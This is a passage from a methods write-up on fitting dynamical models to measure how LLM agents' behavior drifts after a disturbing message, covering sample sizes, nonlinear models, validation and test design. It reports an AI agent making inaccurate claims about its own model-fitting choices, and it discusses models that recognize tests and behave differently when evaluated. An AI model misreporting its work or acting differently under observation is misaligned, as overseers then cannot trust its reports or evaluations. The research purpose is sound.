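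Forking the disturbed and neutral sessions from the same conversation, just before the disturbance, also reduces the number of sessions needed. If the paired scores have a correlation of 0.5, 87 pairs are enough, which is half as many sessions as before. The reduction is smaller at later lags because the two copies diverge.

A parametric model needs even less data because it doesn't estimate each lag separately. The first-order equation describes the response at every lag with two numbers, the initial effect and the carry-over coefficient. Suppose a researcher runs 174 pulse sessions and 174 neutral ones, and measures the 20 turns after the pulse. If the true initial effect is 0.5, the true carry-over coefficient is 0.8, and the errors are independent, the 95% interval for the carry-over coefficient runs from about 0.71 to 0.89, which corresponds to a half-life of about 2 to 6 turns.

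Even this large experiment leaves a wide margin of error. In theory, 348 turns of random on-off input provide the same information, and they fit into four 100-turn sessions. Four sessions would be too few to show how much the response varies between sessions, but 40 would be feasible and give a much more precise estimate. If the response doesn't follow the equation, however, pooling the lags will produce the wrong curve, even if the margin of error is small.

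### Models in order of complexity

The simplest model is a constant, the average score of the neutral sessions. The next adds an immediate effect of the latest message, with no memory. The first-order linear model then adds carry-over:

y[t+1] = a·y[t] + b·u[t] + c

The researcher should simulate the whole curve from the inputs and adjust a, b and c until it comes closest to the data. This avoids the bias that noisy scores cause in a turn-by-turn regression.

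If the agent is nonlinear, this procedure still estimates its best linear approximation, the linear model with the smallest average squared error for a given type of input. *Linear System Identification in a Nonlinear Setting* (2018) examines how nonlinear distortions affect this approximation. The approximation depends on the input, so two experiments can correctly give different slopes. Suppose an agent's immediate response is u − 0.1u³ and the inputs are normally distributed around zero. The best slope is 0.93 if their standard deviation is 0.5, but 0.70 if it is 1. Schoukens and Ljung warn that the usual error bars aren't reliable here. They recommend repeating the experiment with different random inputs and using the spread of the estimates instead.

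A fixed nonlinearity can also go before or after a linear model. In Schoukens and Ljung's example of an immersion heater, water temperature responds linearly to power but not to voltage, so squaring the voltage first makes a linear model work. Engineers call a model with the nonlinearity first a Hammerstein model. This model would suit an agent that barely reacts to mild irritation but reacts strongly to insults.

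A Wiener model applies the nonlinearity after the linear dynamics. This is a natural choice for refusal, because a hidden tendency might decay linearly in log-odds while the experimenter sees only a probability. Suppose the tendency has a carry-over coefficient of 0.8 and the normal refusal rate is 2%. After a message that adds 4 to the log-odds, the rise in the refusal rate halves in about 1.5 turns. After one that adds 8, it takes about 3.2 turns, because the rate stays near 100% at first. A researcher can therefore distinguish a Wiener model from a Hammerstein model by sending pulses of different strengths, since pulse strength changes the size of a Hammerstein model's response but not its half-life.

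If the agent becomes less sensitive as the session grows, the coefficients can depend on context length:

y[t+1] = a(L)·y[t] + b(L)·u[t] + c(L)

where L is the number of tokens in the context. Engineers call such models linear parameter-varying. Since L is known, a regression can estimate, for example, a straight-line change in b, as long as the inputs arrive at many different context lengths. It is worth trying another unit of time first, such as agent steps. Schoukens and Ljung describe how a change of time scale helped to model a buffer tank in a Swedish pulp mill.

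Some changes in behavior are sudden, as when an agent loses its instructions or gets stuck in a loop. A switching model has separate coefficients for each state and a rule for moving between states. If the software logs the event that causes the switch, fitting is straightforward. Otherwise the researcher has to infer the state from the scores. This takes many recorded switches, and the researcher may mistake noise for a real state.

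### Koopman methods and the difference between tokens and turns

Koopman methods look for transformed variables in which a nonlinear system becomes linear. Suppose x is a deviation in tone and w is a deviation in rule-following:

x[t+1] = 0.8 x[t]

w[t+1] = 0.9 w[t] + 0.3 x[t]²

The second equation is nonlinear, but adding s = x² as a third variable makes all three equations linear, with s[t+1] = 0.64 s[t] and w[t+1] = 0.9 w[t] + 0.3 s[t]. For most systems, an exact linear description needs infinitely many such variables, so researchers approximate it with a finite set.

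Inputs complicate matters. If the first equation also contains 0.5u[t], the square becomes

s[t+1] = 0.64 s[t] + 0.8 x[t]·u[t] + 0.25 u[t]²

Because x and u are multiplied, the effect of a message depends on the current state, and the simple linear form no longer holds.

In *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction*, Wilson and Akrout (2026) applied a Koopman method to the tokens within single responses. They converted each token to an embedding, kept the 500 strongest components and added polynomial combinations of some of them. They then fitted one linear model to factual responses and another to hallucinated ones. They classified each new response by which model better predicted each embedding from the one before.

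On 8,000 summaries, the average accuracy across the two classes ranged from 80% to 99%, depending on the embedding model. On two other datasets it was 64–69%. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Wilson and Akrout chose the decision threshold that maximized each reported score. A system fitted to Llama 3 embeddings was 99% accurate on those embeddings but 51–52% accurate on embeddings from the other models, about the same as guessing.

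This is useful for detecting hallucinations, but it is a different task from measuring drift. Nobody applied an input, so the fitted models don't describe how behavior responds to a message. The best-performing embeddings used the words both before and after each token, so predicting one embedding from an adjacent one doesn't show how the text would have developed from its past alone.

Turns also provide far less data than tokens. A linear model of 500 variables has 250,000 coefficients, while a 100-turn session has only 99 transitions. *Guarantees on Dynamical System Distinguishability for LLM Token Generation* proves that classification errors can fall exponentially with the number of tokens, assuming stable linear systems with Gaussian noise. A long response can contain hundreds of tokens, but few experiments will have hundreds of turns, so a Koopman model of drift would have to start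 with a handful of behavioral scores.

One result from that paper does carry over, namely that two systems can have almost the same distribution of values but very different dynamics. For example, an agent with no memory and noise of standard deviation 1 produces the same spread of scores as one with a carry-over coefficient of 0.8 and noise of standard deviation 0.6, so only the order of the scores distinguishes them.

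### Results that should reject a model

The residuals (measured scores minus predicted scores) should contain no pattern that the input could explain. If they correlate with irritability three turns earlier, the model has missed part of the response. In a single record of 100 turns, chance would rarely produce a correlation beyond about ±0.2 at any one lag, but when many lags are checked, a few will exceed that limit. If the residuals correlate only with their own past values, the model may describe the noise incorrectly. Plotting the residuals against turn number, context length and time since compaction can reveal changes that the equation leaves out.

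A model should also predict responses to input shapes that were not used to fit it. *ASIA* (Piga and Forgione, 2026) tested an AI agent that builds models of physical systems, including a small drone. For the drone, the agent could fit models to three kinds of flight: smooth oscillations of changing frequency, random commands and abrupt steps. It compared models by leaving out one kind at a time, and the final test used a fourth kind held back for that purpose. An experiment on drift could fit a model to on-off sequences and test it on single pulses and steps.

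The fitting data needs to cover both the range of inputs and the states the system will reach. Schoukens and Ljung tested a nonlinear oscillator model on two inputs with almost the same maximum amplitude and frequency content. The model failed on one because that input drove the oscillator into states absent from the fitting data.

These tests should use simulation, in which the model runs on its own output, rather than one-step prediction from measured values. In a water-tank example from Schoukens and Ljung, the same model had an error of 4.62% in simulation and 0.057% in one-step prediction.

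The last requirement is that the model beat a constant. The standard score is

fit = 100 × (1 − error of the model / error of a constant)

where both errors are root-mean-square. A fit of zero or less on new sessions means that the model adds nothing to the average. But even a perfect model can score low on a noisy session. With random on-off input, the 0.8 equation and noise of standard deviation 1, the best possible fit is about 8%. If 50 new sessions receive the same input sequence and the researcher predicts their average, it rises to about 68%. Without that averaging, a researcher could discard a correct model.

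The person or program that fits the models must not have access to the final test data. Piga and Forgione list hidden leakage of test data as a limitation of their system. In *ASPIRE*, Derner, Kubalík and Babuška (2026) kept the test data out of their AI agent's reach and had separate software calculate the test error. All 30 of their runs produced valid models, but in nine the agent made inaccurate or unsupported claims about how it had chosen the model's structure. Anyone who delegates the fitting should therefore check the logs as well as the test error.

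### If the agent recognizes the test

A user who is pleasant for ten turns, insults the agent once and then returns to garden planning may look artificial. If the agent recognizes the session as a test, it may respond differently than it would to a real user.

The evidence that recognizing a test affects drift is mixed. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, two judges rated the questions 6 out of 7 on average for how much they looked like a test. The more test-like questions didn't show more or less drift than the others. In most conditions, the tested models mentioned being tested in 11–15% of their reasoning. After 100 harmful examples in the prompt, the share rose to 75%, with no measurable drift. The examples may have caused no drift, or recognizing the test may have suppressed it. The paper also cites one study in which mentions of testing had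 little effect on behavior and another in which researchers trained a model to behave differently during tests.

If the agent recognizes the test from the start, disturbed and neutral sessions are affected alike, so much of the effect cancels when the researcher subtracts one from the other. The half-life estimated from the difference would still describe an agent that recognizes it is being tested. Recognition that starts with the insult doesn't cancel, and if it makes the agent more careful from then on, the experimenter will record a lasting response that an ordinary user's insult might never cause. If suspicion builds up over several odd messages, later pulses will have different effects from earlier ones, and the agent will appear to violate time invariance.

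The experimenter can make the input more plausible by giving the user a reason to be irritable, such as a build that keeps failing. Neutral sessions need the same failures, or the experiment will measure the response to the failures. Half of the disturbed sessions could use abrupt, unexplained irritation. If the two versions give different half-lives at the same rated irritability, the explanation for the user's mood matters, possibly because the abrupt version looks like a test. Counting mentions of testing in each group would help check this, though a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.
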